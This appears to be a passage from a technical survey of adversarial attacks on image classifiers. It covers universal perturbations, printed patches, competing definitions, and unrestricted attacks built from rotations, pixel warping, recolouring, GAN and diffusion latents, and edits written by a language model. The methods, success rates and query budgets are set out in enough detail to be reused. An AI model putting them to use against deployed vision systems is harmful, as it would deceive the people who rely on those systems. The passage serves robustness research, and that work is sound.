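With 10,000 ImageNet training images and an $L_\infty$ budget of 10 brightness levels, a single perturbation changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on which of six networks was attacked. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, still changed the labels of over 30% of new photographs. The budget was two and a half times the usual 4/255, and the networks date from 2016 or earlier and had no defences. The percentages include every change of label, even the occasional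 change from a wrong label to the right one.

Some of these perturbations also worked on networks they were not made for. The one computed for the network VGG-19 changed between 53% and 74% of labels on the other five. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues think this is because the decision boundary has a similar orientation near many different images. They also found that the networks gave most of the altered images one of a few dominant labels, which may occupy especially large regions of the image space.

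A universal perturbation suits an attacker who can't see the input in advance or has no time to compute a new perturbation. Applying it takes one addition per image, and the attacker can give it to others who know nothing about the model. Recent work extends the idea to models that handle images and text together. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs one bounded image perturbation with one replacement word for the text, and learns both on a surrogate model. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also attacks image and text at once, but needs only queries to the victim model.

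Stickers, called adversarial patches, are the standard unbounded universal attack. Brown, Mané and colleagues optimised one patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it didn't depend on any particular background. In their demonstration, a network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the printed patch next to the banana, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

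*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) distinguishes universal patches from patches made for a specific vehicle or scene. A patch's area limits how many pixels it can change. One covering 5% of a 224 by 224 photograph changes at most about 2,500 pixels, so it respects an $L_0$ budget of that size. Most people would still call it unbounded, since nothing limits how much each of those pixels changes.

### Six borderline cases

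The table applies the three main definitions to six cases. It extends the contest's standard from birds and bicycles to other labels, and "if confident" also assumes that the human judges agree.

| Case | Song and colleagues | Brown and colleagues (contest) | Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog edited in where a cat was; model still answers "cat" | Yes | If confident | No |
| Meaningless image with a confident label | No | No | No |
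| Unmodified photograph that the model gets wrong | Yes | If confident | No |
| Conspicuous sticker | Yes, if the scene looks realistic | If confident | Usually no |
| Change bounded in latent space but not in pixels | Yes, if realistic | If confident | Yes, if it looks unmodified |
| Change bounded by perceptual distance | Yes, if realistic | If confident | Unclear |

In the first case, the edited cat, the picture now shows a dog but the model still answers "cat". This disagreement with people meets Song and colleagues' definition, but the example fails Fazlija and colleagues' first condition because the human label has changed. It is an invariance-based adversarial example, in which the model's answer stays the same although the correct answer has changed.

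But the verdict depends on the choice of original, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Call the edited picture $x^*$, and let $x_1$ be a dog photograph and $x_2$ a cat photograph, both of which the model gets right. Then

$$f(x^*) \ne f(x_1), \;\; o(x^*) = o(x_1) \qquad \text{but} \qquad f(x^*) = f(x_2), \;\; o(x^*) \ne o(x_2)$$

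Under the *SCOOTER* definition, $x^*$ could count as an adversarial example if the attacker started from the dog photograph, since only the model's label changed, but not if they started from the cat photograph, which would make it an invariance-based attack. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) add in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that invariance-based attacks become trivial without a bound, because the attacker can submit any unaltered dog photograph that the model classifies as a cat.

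If the model answers "dog", it is correct, and the image is not an adversarial example under any of the three definitions. A norm-bounded test with a large enough budget would still record an attack. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an $L_2$ distance of 19, and such a test would also record an attack if a model correctly answered "pineapple" for that image. Labelling such images automatically is risky. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that an earlier algorithm for making them assigned wrong labels, and used human labels instead.

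The meaningless images come from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They repeatedly mutated images and kept the ones that raised a network's confidence, until the network classified them as digits or familiar objects with more than 99% confidence, though people saw only static or abstract patterns. They called these fooling images. All three definitions exclude them because people can't give them a correct label. Song and colleagues' crowd workers could answer "N/A", the contest accepts only obvious birds and bicycles, and *SCOOTER* requires an original with a correct label.

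This exclusion leaves out inputs that matter for security. A thief might unlock a stolen phone by holding up a patterned card that doesn't depict anything, and a classifier that labels static as a lion is surely making a mistake. OpenAI's broad definition covers both cases. Tramèr and colleagues give the oracle an extra answer, a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody can label. Their version of the broad definition then includes fooling images, because a classifier that must choose an ordinary class can't match the oracle's answer of "garbage".

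Many of Nguyen and colleagues' patterns are borderline cases because they contain a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". People wouldn't name the object unprompted, but can often see the connection once they know the label. Workers who had to pick from a list might therefore judge these images differently from workers who could answer "N/A".

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassified. Their dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 pictures from 200 classes. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 photographs and deleted those the networks classified correctly, which left 8,925. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear pictures by hand. Graduate students labelled about 90% of the dataset correctly,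 while DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, managed about 2%.

Under Song and colleagues' definition, these photographs are adversarial examples whenever the model under test misclassifies them. They also fit OpenAI's broad definition, since Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately selected them to defeat a model, and the contest allows the same kind of search. But the filter required only low confidence in the right class, not high confidence in a wrong one, so some of the errors might not be confident enough for the contest. *SCOOTER* excludes all of them because it requires the model to be right about $x$ and wrong about $x'$, which is impossible when the photograph is unmodified and $x' = x$. Whether an ImageNet-A photograph is an adversarial example also depends on the model, since a newer classifier may label it correctly.

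People can still see a banana when the toaster sticker is present, so the attack meets Song and colleagues' definition. It also meets the contest's standard if the classifier gives the wrong label with high confidence. The sticker doesn't look like a toaster, which matters because a pasted photograph of a real toaster would make "toaster" a reasonable answer, and the judges might well disagree. Under *SCOOTER*, a patch pasted digitally over a photograph would normally fail the third condition. A printed sticker on a real table is harder to judge, since people might find the scene odd without thinking that anyone had altered the photograph.

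Some attackers limit the change in latent space, the compact internal code from which a generative model produces an image. A small step in the code can change colours, shapes or backgrounds, so the pixel values may change a lot. Fazlija and colleagues deliberately count these attacks as unrestricted, because their definition rules out only norm limits on the input itself. Song and colleagues' own attack adds a soft penalty for moving too far from a random starting code. "Unrestricted" attacks can therefore have a budget. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025), which limits meaning rather than pixels, loosening the constraint had the familiar effect of producing more successful attacks but less natural images.

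A limit on perceptual distance causes the most disagreement. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use LPIPS distance. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of a neural network's internal responses to $x$, suitably scaled, the attacker must satisfy

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

Laidlaw and colleagues place this perceptual threat model between the norm ball and the unrestricted case. It contains most small-norm attacks and slight spatial distortions, but not visible patches. Zhang and colleagues list the same attack as unrestricted. Fazlija and colleagues discuss perceptual limits among restricted attacks, yet this one is an $L_2$ limit in a network's internal space, much like the latent limits they accept as unrestricted. The wording of their definition does not seem to distinguish the two kinds of limit.

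A distance that could replace the oracle would in effect solve the classification task. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance and one labelled image per class, a classifier could give each new image the label of the nearest labelled image and always agree with the oracle.

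## Crafting unrestricted attacks by transformation and image generation

No known distance always agrees with human labels, so an attacker who wants to go beyond the norm ball needs another way to change an image a lot without changing what it shows. Most unrestricted attacks search over the settings of a realistic change, such as the angle of a rotation, instead of over free pixel values. If $T(x; \phi)$ is the image that results from applying the settings $\phi$ to $x$, the attack problem becomes

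$$\max_{\phi \in \Phi} \; \text{loss}(\theta, T(x; \phi), y)$$

where $\Phi$ is the range of settings that the attacker expects to be harmless. Norm-bounded attacks are the special case $T(x; \delta) = x + \delta$. Everything now depends on whether the label really does survive throughout $\Phi$. This is a safe assumption for small rotations but a gamble for image generators, which can produce a different object.

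### Rotating and shifting

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used just three settings: an angle $r$ and a shift of $(a, b)$ pixels. A pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre of the image, moves to

$$u' = u \cos r - v \sin r + a, \qquad v' = u \sin r + v \cos r + b$$

They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for their ImageNet photographs. Black pixels filled the empty corners. They searched these settings in three ways:

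- Grid search tries 31 angles with five shifts in each direction, or $31 \times 5 \times 5 = 775$ combinations.
- The "worst of ten" attack tries ten random combinations and keeps the most damaging.
- The gradient attack takes 200 steps of PGD on the three settings.

The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks, in percent.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
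| One random rotation and shift | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient attack | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random transformation. In pixel space, by contrast, gradients are by far the best guide. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many low peaks where a gradient attack gets stuck, and on MNIST they also found large flat areas with no slope to follow. An attacker who can change thousands of pixel values can usually find another direction that increases the loss, but here there are only three settings to vary. Having so few also makes exhaustive search feasible, which it isn't in pixel space. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy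 and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most adversarial rotations and shifts.

Rotating a picture pushes its corners out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the networks had failed because part of the object was missing. They added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained new networks on the bordered images. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

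Training against $L_\infty$ attacks gave almost no protection. Under grid search, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 6.0% accuracy, and an MNIST network had 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for an ordinary MNIST network. Combining rotations with pixel perturbations reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

People can easily see that a photograph is tilted by 30 degrees, so these attacks suit an attacker who only has to preserve the content. They need very little access to the model. Ten queries, chosen in advance, were enough to fool the CIFAR-10 network on most images.

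### Bending the picture

A rotation moves all the pixels together, but *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives each pixel its own displacement $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$, which sets where in the original image its value is taken from. That location usually falls between four pixels, so the attack averages their values, giving closer pixels more weight. For example, a point a quarter of the way from a black pixel (0) to a white one (1) gets the value 0.25. Because this average changes smoothly with the displacement, the attacker can compute gradients with respect to the displacement.

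The attack, called stAdv, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \tau \sum_{p} \sum_{q \text{ next to } p} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

The first term is Carlini and Wagner's margin between the scores of the target label and the highest-scoring other label. The second term, weighted by $\tau$, penalises differences in how neighbouring pixels move. Shifting the whole image five pixels to the left adds nothing to this penalty, but breaking a straight line in two adds a lot.

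stAdv succeeded against undefended networks on at least 98.8% of images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The altered digits looked slightly bent, as handwriting often does. Xiao and colleagues also bent a photograph of a mountain bike in different ways to make a classifier label it "goldfish", "Maltese dog" and "tabby cat". Nearly 90% of the displacement was on the bike itself.

Adversarial training helped against stAdv, but less than it does against pixel attacks. stAdv succeeded 28% to 50% of the time on networks trained to resist norm-bounded attacks, while FGSM and Carlini–Wagner never exceeded 23%. But the comparison favours stAdv, because the other two attacks had to stay within the budgets used in training and stAdv had no fixed budget.

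### Changing the colours

The panda with orange fur is an example of a type of attack that Hosseini and Poovendran introduced in 2018. They described each pixel by hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue, and shifted only the hue and saturation. Brightness carries most of the outlines and shading, so people can still recognise the object by its shape. If every pixel shifts by the same amount, the attacker has only two numbers to search over.

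Such shifts can produce blue strawberries or green faces. Later attacks change colours more selectively. ColorFool treats regions differently depending on what they show. Bhattad and colleagues altered colour in one attack, cAdv, and texture in another. Natural Color Fool uses a library of realistic colour distributions and then searches near the promising ones.

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) compared several attacks using ResNet-50 as the surrogate model. In this test, colour changes transferred between networks better than pixel noise did. Plain PGD fooled ResNet-50 on 94.4% of images and nine other networks on an average of 23.8%. The corresponding rates were 92.5% and 32.3% for cAdv, and 91.4% and 36.9% for Natural Color Fool, both of which change colours.

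The order differs between studies, however. Huang and Tang found that Natural Color Fool also transferred better than S²I-FGSM, a pixel attack built for transfer. Chen and colleagues, who averaged over many surrogates, found the reverse. In their tests, S²I-FGSM reduced the average accuracy of eleven networks from 89.4% to 41.9%, while Natural Color Fool reduced it only to 58.4%. Transfer rates depend heavily on the surrogate and on the pixel attack's budget, so small differences between published rates are weak evidence that one attack transfers better than another.

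### Patches

A patch attack searches over the picture on a sticker. Let $A(p, x, l, t)$ be the photograph $x$ with the patch $p$ pasted at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size. The attacker solves

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x, l, t} \big[ \log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)) \big]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the label they want and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over photographs, locations and transformations. In practice they paste the patch into a batch of photographs in random positions, average the gradients with respect to the patch, take a step and repeat. A pattern that works from only one angle has a low average, so the search moves away from it. This averaging is why the "toaster" sticker made by Brown, Mané and colleagues still worked when they printed it and put it on a table. Shaar and colleagues use the same device, called expectation over transformations,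 to make their images survive resizing and cropping.

People can also wear a patch. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which eyeglass frames caused face-recognition models to misclassify the wearer. Nearly all the work is in optimising the pattern before the attack, which somebody with access to the model, or to a good surrogate, has to do only once. Anybody can then print the pattern.

### Edits written by a language model

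All the attacks so far require somebody to choose the type of transformation in advance. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, leave most of this choice to software. Their Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA) searches over written instructions, which it obtains from Gemma 4 E4B, a language model that also accepts images. An image editor, FLUX.2 klein, carries them out. The attacker sees only the victim model's confidence scores and proceeds as follows:

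1. Show the language model the photograph and its label, and ask for three instructions: one for the background, one for the weather or lighting, and one for the material or colour of surfaces.
2. Have the editor produce the three pictures and query the victim model with each. The score of a picture is the victim's confidence in the best wrong label minus its confidence in the right one.
3. Join the best instruction to the others one at a time, and keep each combination that raises the score.
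4. If a score is above zero, have the language model compare the picture with the original. It rejects the picture if the main subject has changed or the edit looks implausible.
5. If no picture passes, ask for new instructions that refine the best kind of edit and avoid what the worse ones had in common. Give up after 100 queries.

If snow on the ground scores $-0.20$ and evening light scores $-0.35$, neither alone fools the model, but the two together might score $+0.05$ and fool it.

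Song, Go and Jung tested eight ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 photographs. ASA succeeded on 77.9% of images against MambaVision, the most resistant, and on 97.7% against an adversarially trained Inception-v3. Successful attacks took an average of 6 to 14 queries. The strongest earlier attack in their comparison succeeded on 20.9% to 82.6% of images under the same limit. However, most of the earlier attacks were restricted to a norm budget, so ASA could alter images much more freely.

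The two highest success rates, 95.9% and 97.7%, were against adversarially trained networks, so adversarial training didn't protect them from fog and new backgrounds. The result doesn't show that the training made them weaker, because they also use older Inception designs.

An instruction that works on one photograph may work on others of the same class. Song, Go and Jung applied each successful instruction unchanged to 50 new photographs per class, 21,500 in total, and the networks misclassified 42% to 44% of the results on average. They apparently counted photographs that a network already misclassified before the edit, so this rate should be compared with a baseline. With instructions from a version of ASA without the guided search, the networks misclassified 27% to 31%. The guided search therefore seems to add somewhat more than ten percentage points to the error rate.

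It also matters that a language model, not a person, checked the pictures. The researchers counted an attack as failed if the victim model predicted another ImageNet class named in the instruction, since "seashore" is hardly an error when the instruction asked for a beach. This affected between 0.9% and 6.5% of the instructions.

### Searching a GAN's latent space

In 2018, Song and colleagues created attack images without starting from a photograph. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Their generator also takes a label, so the attacker can choose the digit 4, for example, and get a different 4 from each code.

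The attacker picks a source label, such as 4, a target label, such as 9, and a random starting code $z^0$. They then look for a code $z$ whose image $g(z, y_{\text{source}})$ people will read as a 4 and the victim model as a 9, by minimising

$$J_{\text{fool}} + \lambda_1 J_{\text{near}} + \lambda_2 J_{\text{class}}$$

The three terms are:

- $J_{\text{fool}} = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$, which falls as the victim model becomes more confident that the image is a 9.
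- $J_{\text{near}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_i \max(|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon, \, 0)$, which is zero while each of the code's $m$ numbers stays within $\varepsilon$ of its starting value and grows once any of them goes further. Without this term, the search might produce the same 4 every time.
- $J_{\text{class}} = -\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$, where $c$ is a second classifier, trained together with the GAN. The term falls as $c$ becomes more confident that the image is a 4.

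The second classifier stands in for people during the search. It is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the victim model. Song and colleagues hoped this was the case but didn't prove it. They explain the attack's success by applying Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument to the numbers in the code instead of the pixels.

The search can fail by producing an image that really is a 9 or that shows no digit at all, so Song and colleagues had crowd workers label the images. The workers' majority vote matched the official label on 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits, so the check was reliable.

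They first attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change certain predictions. They generated 1,000 images per digit against each classifier and kept only those it misclassified. Workers gave the intended label to 86.6% of the images made against a defence by Raghunathan and colleagues, and to 88.8% of those made against one by Kolter and Wong. For perturbations of up to 0.1, the proven upper limits on the attack success rate were 35.0% and 5.8%, respectively.

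The 88.8% and 5.8% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the share of already successful images that people accept and the second is the share of given digits on which a bounded attack could work. The proofs remain valid, as Song and colleagues say, because the attack doesn't perturb a given digit. The experiment does show that a classifier with such a proof still misclassifies thousands of legible digits, and that an attacker can find them. The digit 1 was the hardest to fake, with workers accepting only about half of the 1s.

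Song and colleagues then attacked adversarially trained networks, this time aiming for a particular wrong label. They succeeded 85.2% of the time on Mądry's MNIST network, 84.2% on a network that classifies photographs of house numbers, and 91.1% on one that classifies faces as female or male. Bounded attacks, which could aim for any wrong label, had succeeded 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% of the time, respectively.

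An attacker can also raise PGD's success rate by giving it a larger budget. With a budget of 0.31, PGD matched the GAN attack against the first certified classifier, but its digits looked obviously altered. Workers shown an attacked digit beside a real one picked out the PGD digit 92.9% of the time and the GAN digit 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The images transferred poorly. Ordinary networks correctly classified 93% to 95% of the digits made to fool Mądry's network. Adding noise of up to 0.3 per pixel lowered their accuracy to between 74% and 78%, so the noise caused most of the errors. The tasks were also very simple, partly because digits and faces are easy for workers to label. Huang and Tang blame unstable training and poor image quality for the limits of GAN attacks, and recent work on photographs mostly uses diffusion models.

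### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, somebody takes an image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t} \, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t} \, \epsilon$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases, so $x_t$ goes from a clean picture to pure static. A neural network sees $x_t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To make a new image, the user starts from static and repeats three operations:

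1. Ask the network which part of the current picture is noise.
2. Subtract that noise and rescale, which gives an estimate of the finished image, $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t} \, \hat{\epsilon}) / \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$.
3. Mix this estimate with a little less noise than before to get $x_{t-1}$.

Suppose a pixel has a true value of 0.5 and noise of 1. At $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.64$, its noisy value is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.0$. If the network predicts the noise correctly, its estimate of the true value is $(1.0 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$. At the next noise level, with $\bar{\alpha}_{t-1} = 0.81$, the pixel becomes $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.44 \times 1 \approx 0.89$. Real predictions are imperfect, especially when there is a lot of noise, so the model needs many small steps, which determine the layout first and then fill in detail.

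A text prompt or class label can steer the network's predictions. Models such as Stable Diffusion reduce computation by running the process on a compact latent code, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

DDIM, one common scheme, reuses the predicted noise in step 3 instead of drawing new noise, so the same starting point always leads to the same image. This lets DDIM inversion run the steps approximately backwards, from a real photograph to the noisy latent from which the model would rebuild it. An attacker can then change that latent slightly and have the model denoise it again. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found eighteen papers that use diffusion to attack image classifiers, and distinguished attacks that perturb a latent from those that guide the denoising.

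### Optimising an inverted photograph

DiffAttack and ACA perturb the latent. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, describe the procedure, which is essentially PGD with a diffusion model between the perturbation and the classifier:

1. Encode the photograph and invert it to a noisy latent $z_T$.
2. Denoise $z_T$, decode the result and show it to a surrogate classifier.
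3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to $z_T$, and combine it with the gradients from earlier rounds.
4. Move every entry of $z_T$ a small step in the direction of the sign, and keep the latent within a set distance of where it started.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The gradient in step 3 has to pass back through every denoising step, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. ACA computes the gradient only as far as the finished latent and multiplies it by a constant instead of passing it back through the denoising steps. DiffAttack inverts the photograph only part of the way. It also tries to disrupt the diffusion model's attention, the mechanism that links parts of the picture to words in the prompt.

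Small changes to the latent can alter the content of the picture, and maximising the loss encourages such changes. If a plane turns into a bird, a classifier that stops predicting "plane" has not really been fooled. Jiang and colleagues therefore split their attack, APA, into two stages. They first fine-tune the diffusion model on the one photograph until it reproduces that photograph even from a disturbed latent, and only then optimise the latent. The APA-GC version recomputes intermediate results to get the true gradient instead of using ACA's shortcut.

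In Chen and colleagues' tests, DiffAttack reduced the average accuracy of the eleven networks from 89.4% to 39.4%, ACA reduced it to 38.6% and APA-GC to 17.7%. These are transfer attacks, so the attacker never saw the networks under test. The choice of surrogate also matters a lot. Song, Go and Jung found that DiffAttack fooled eleven networks, including the surrogate, an average of 58.5% of the time with Swin as the surrogate and 76.3% with ConvNeXt.

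The denoising may be unnecessary. Shaar and colleagues directly optimise the code of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, with a penalty for pixel changes above 16/255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their attack averaged 89.9% over nine networks, including the surrogate, compared with 51.1% for DiffAttack. The attack is a hybrid because it searches a generative model's code but also has a soft norm limit.

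### Steering each denoising step

The other approach leaves the starting latent alone and pushes the image towards the wrong label while the model is still making it. AdvDiff, by Dai, Liang and Xiao, works like this, and so does Huang and Tang's ScoreAdv. Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a cat that the classifier calls a dog. At each step, the diffusion model, with "cat" as its condition, proposes a slightly cleaner picture $\bar{x}_{t-1}$. The attacker then adds the classifier's gradient:

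$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} = \bar{x}_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2 \, s \, \nabla \log p_f(y_{\text{dog}} \mid \bar{x}_{t-1})$$

Here $p_f$ is the probability that the classifier assigns, $s$ sets how strongly the gradient changes the image, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the noise variance at that step. The diffusion model moves the image towards a natural cat, the gradient moves it towards the label "dog", and the next denoising step removes some of what looks unnatural.

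The classifier was trained on clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one may be misleading. Jiang and colleagues add a similar push in APA, but they give the classifier an estimate of the finished image, mixed with the original photograph, instead of the noisy one.

AdvDiff and ScoreAdv can start from pure static, in which case they create a new cat. If the attacker wants a likeness of a particular photograph, ScoreAdv finds the regions of that photograph that matter most to the classifier and blends them in at every step. After a complete run it adjusts the starting noise towards the target label and runs again. Huang and Tang report these success rates, in percent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

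| Attack | On ResNet-50 | On nine other networks, average |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 87.0 | 45.6 |
| AdvDiff | 92.1 | 49.7 |
| ScoreAdv | 97.6 | 51.2 |

All three transferred better than the colour attacks in the same test. The differences among the three are small, and attacks that generate a new picture are less constrained than one that must preserve a given photograph.

### The adversarial distribution

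Zhang, Zhang and Wischik worked out in 2024 why adding a gradient to each step is a sensible thing to do. Chen and colleagues restate the derivation, which begins with the familiar trade-off between staying close to the original and reaching a wrong label:

$$\min_x \; d(x_{\text{ori}}, x) + c \, \mathcal{L}(x, y_{\text{tar}})$$

Instead of looking for the single best image, treat good images as likely and bad ones as unlikely, by giving each image a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

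$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \;\propto\; \underbrace{e^{-c \, \mathcal{L}(x, y_{\text{tar}})}}_{p_{\text{victim}}} \times \underbrace{e^{-d(x_{\text{ori}}, x)}}_{p_{\text{distance}}}$$

The factor $p_{\text{victim}}$ favours images that the victim model classifies as the target label. If the loss is the usual negative logarithm of the model's probability for that label, this factor is that probability raised to the power $c$. The factor $p_{\text{distance}}$ favours images close to the original. The two factors are multiplied, so an image must score reasonably well on both.

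With $c = 1$, the original photograph, at distance 0 and with a target probability of 0.001, has a weight of 0.001. A real picture of the target class, at distance 10 and with probability 0.99, has a weight of about 0.00004. An altered photograph, at distance 2 and with probability 0.5, has a weight of $e^{-2} \times 0.5 \approx 0.068$. If these were the only three candidates, sampling would return the altered photograph more than 98% of the time.

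If the distance factor is constant inside a norm ball and zero outside, the formula describes a norm-bounded attack. The factor can also be a diffusion model that reconstructs the original, in which case the formula favours natural-looking images that resemble the original, regardless of how much their pixel values differ from it.

With a diffusion model, each denoising step draws from a bell curve with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$. The attacker spreads the victim factor over all $T$ steps, so that each step gets its $T$th root. Close to the mean, the logarithm of this root is nearly a straight line with slope $\frac{c}{T} g_t$, where $g_t = -\nabla \mathcal{L}$. Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a straight line moves its centre and leaves its width alone. The new mean is

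$$\mu_t + \frac{c}{T} \, \Sigma_t \, g_t$$

This is the ordinary denoising step plus a multiple of the classifier's gradient, which is what ScoreAdv adds.

### Queries in place of gradients

The gradient $g_t$ is available only to an attacker who has the victim model or trusts a surrogate. Chen and colleagues replaced it with an estimate from queries. They work with Stable Diffusion and 20 denoising steps, of which they use the last five:

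1. Invert the photograph over the last five steps.
2. Spend up to 120 queries finding a change to the latent that makes the victim's most likely wrong label more probable, and move no entry of the latent by more than 0.1. Each query shows the victim a decoded picture.
3. Denoise by one step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the picture is clean.

This gives six rounds of queries, one before the denoising starts and one after each of the five steps, for at most $6 \times 120 = 720$ queries per image. Of the six query attacks designed for pixels that they tried for step 2, ZOsignSGD worked best. It resembles NES but compares each random change with the current image rather than with the opposite change.

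The new attack reduced average accuracy across the eleven victim networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, from 89.4% to 12.1%, or to 21.3% with half the queries. APA-GC, the best transfer attack, reduced it to 17.7%. The new attack's images had an FID of 59.6, compared with 72.0 for APA-GC and 57.8 for the clean photographs. FID measures how far the statistics of a set of images are from those of a reference set, so lower is better.

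In this comparison, the new attack can query each victim model hundreds of times, while a transfer attack cannot query it at all but needs full access to another model. If queries are available, an attacker who only wants an error could perturb pixels instead, since Square Attack needs far fewer queries against an undefended ResNet-50. Working in the latent space is therefore justified more by how the images look and by what norm-bounded defences fail to cover than by efficiency.

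Some methods that work well on pixels do badly on latents. Square Attack left accuracy at 24.1% after 720 queries, and SimBA, which changes one entry at a time, left it at 70.8%. Methods that change the whole latent with every query did best. Attacks are also weaker when the permitted change is smaller. With a limit of 0.02 per entry instead of 0.1, two victim networks still classified 78.9% of images correctly.

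Chen and colleagues can also steer the denoising without a gradient from the victim. One option adds the victim's current runner-up label to the prompt. This requires one extra query per step and lowers average accuracy to 6.1%, but it worsens the FID to 67.4 and sometimes adds visible features of the other class. A second option searches for a slight change to the numerical form of the original prompt. It requires up to 61 extra queries per step but hardly affects the FID. Neither option lowers accuracy much without changes to the latent. On ResNet-50, the runner-up prompt alone left accuracy at 85.2%.

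For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran a decision-based attack on ResNet-50. The attack got weaker with more queries, leaving the model with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200. Its images lie on the decision boundary, and many are classified correctly again when rounded to 8-bit brightness levels.

The average accuracy of four adversarially trained Inception networks fell from 83.2% to 9.6% with 720 queries, compared with 16.5% under APA-GC. These networks were trained to resist pixel perturbations, so the result is little evidence of how defences designed for generated images would perform.

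### Access, cost and visual flaws

The table compares the families by what the attacker needs, what each image costs and what tends to go wrong with the picture.

| Family | Access to the victim model | Cost | Typical visual flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | Outputs | 10 to 775 queries per image | Tilted picture, black corners |
| Pixel displacement | Gradients | One optimisation per image | Bent outlines |
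| Recolouring | Outputs, gradients or a surrogate | A search over colours for each image | Unlikely colours |
| Patch | Gradients or a surrogate | One long optimisation, then only printing | Conspicuous sticker |
| Written edits (ASA) | Confidence scores | At most 100 queries, about 26 seconds per image | New background, weather or surfaces |
| GAN search | Gradients | Training a generator, then one search per image | Malformed objects, wrong class |
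| Optimised diffusion latent | None, with a surrogate | Repeated denoising and gradients for each image | Extra objects, redrawn scenes, distorted textures |
| Guided denoising | Gradients or a surrogate | A gradient at every step, often several runs | A new subject, traces of the target class |
| Query-guided diffusion | Confidence scores | 360 to 720 queries per image | Altered fine texture |

The times depend on the hardware. Song, Go and Jung measured 26 seconds on a high-end data-centre GPU, compared with 132 to 1,052 seconds for earlier query attacks, some of which also needed hours of preparation. On a different GPU, Chen and colleagues' attack took about 6 seconds per image against ResNet-50, with 360 queries.

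The flaws are visible in Chen and colleagues' sample pictures. ACA added a second aircraft to one photograph and redrew the surroundings of a van, a tank and a motorcyclist. APA kept the layout but warped a brick wall and left scribbles on a racetrack. DiffAttack stayed closer to the originals but fooled fewer networks. Chen and colleagues' own attack mostly changed fine detail, such as the ground and the lettering on a licence plate. Changing the lettering would be a serious flaw if the task were to read the plate.

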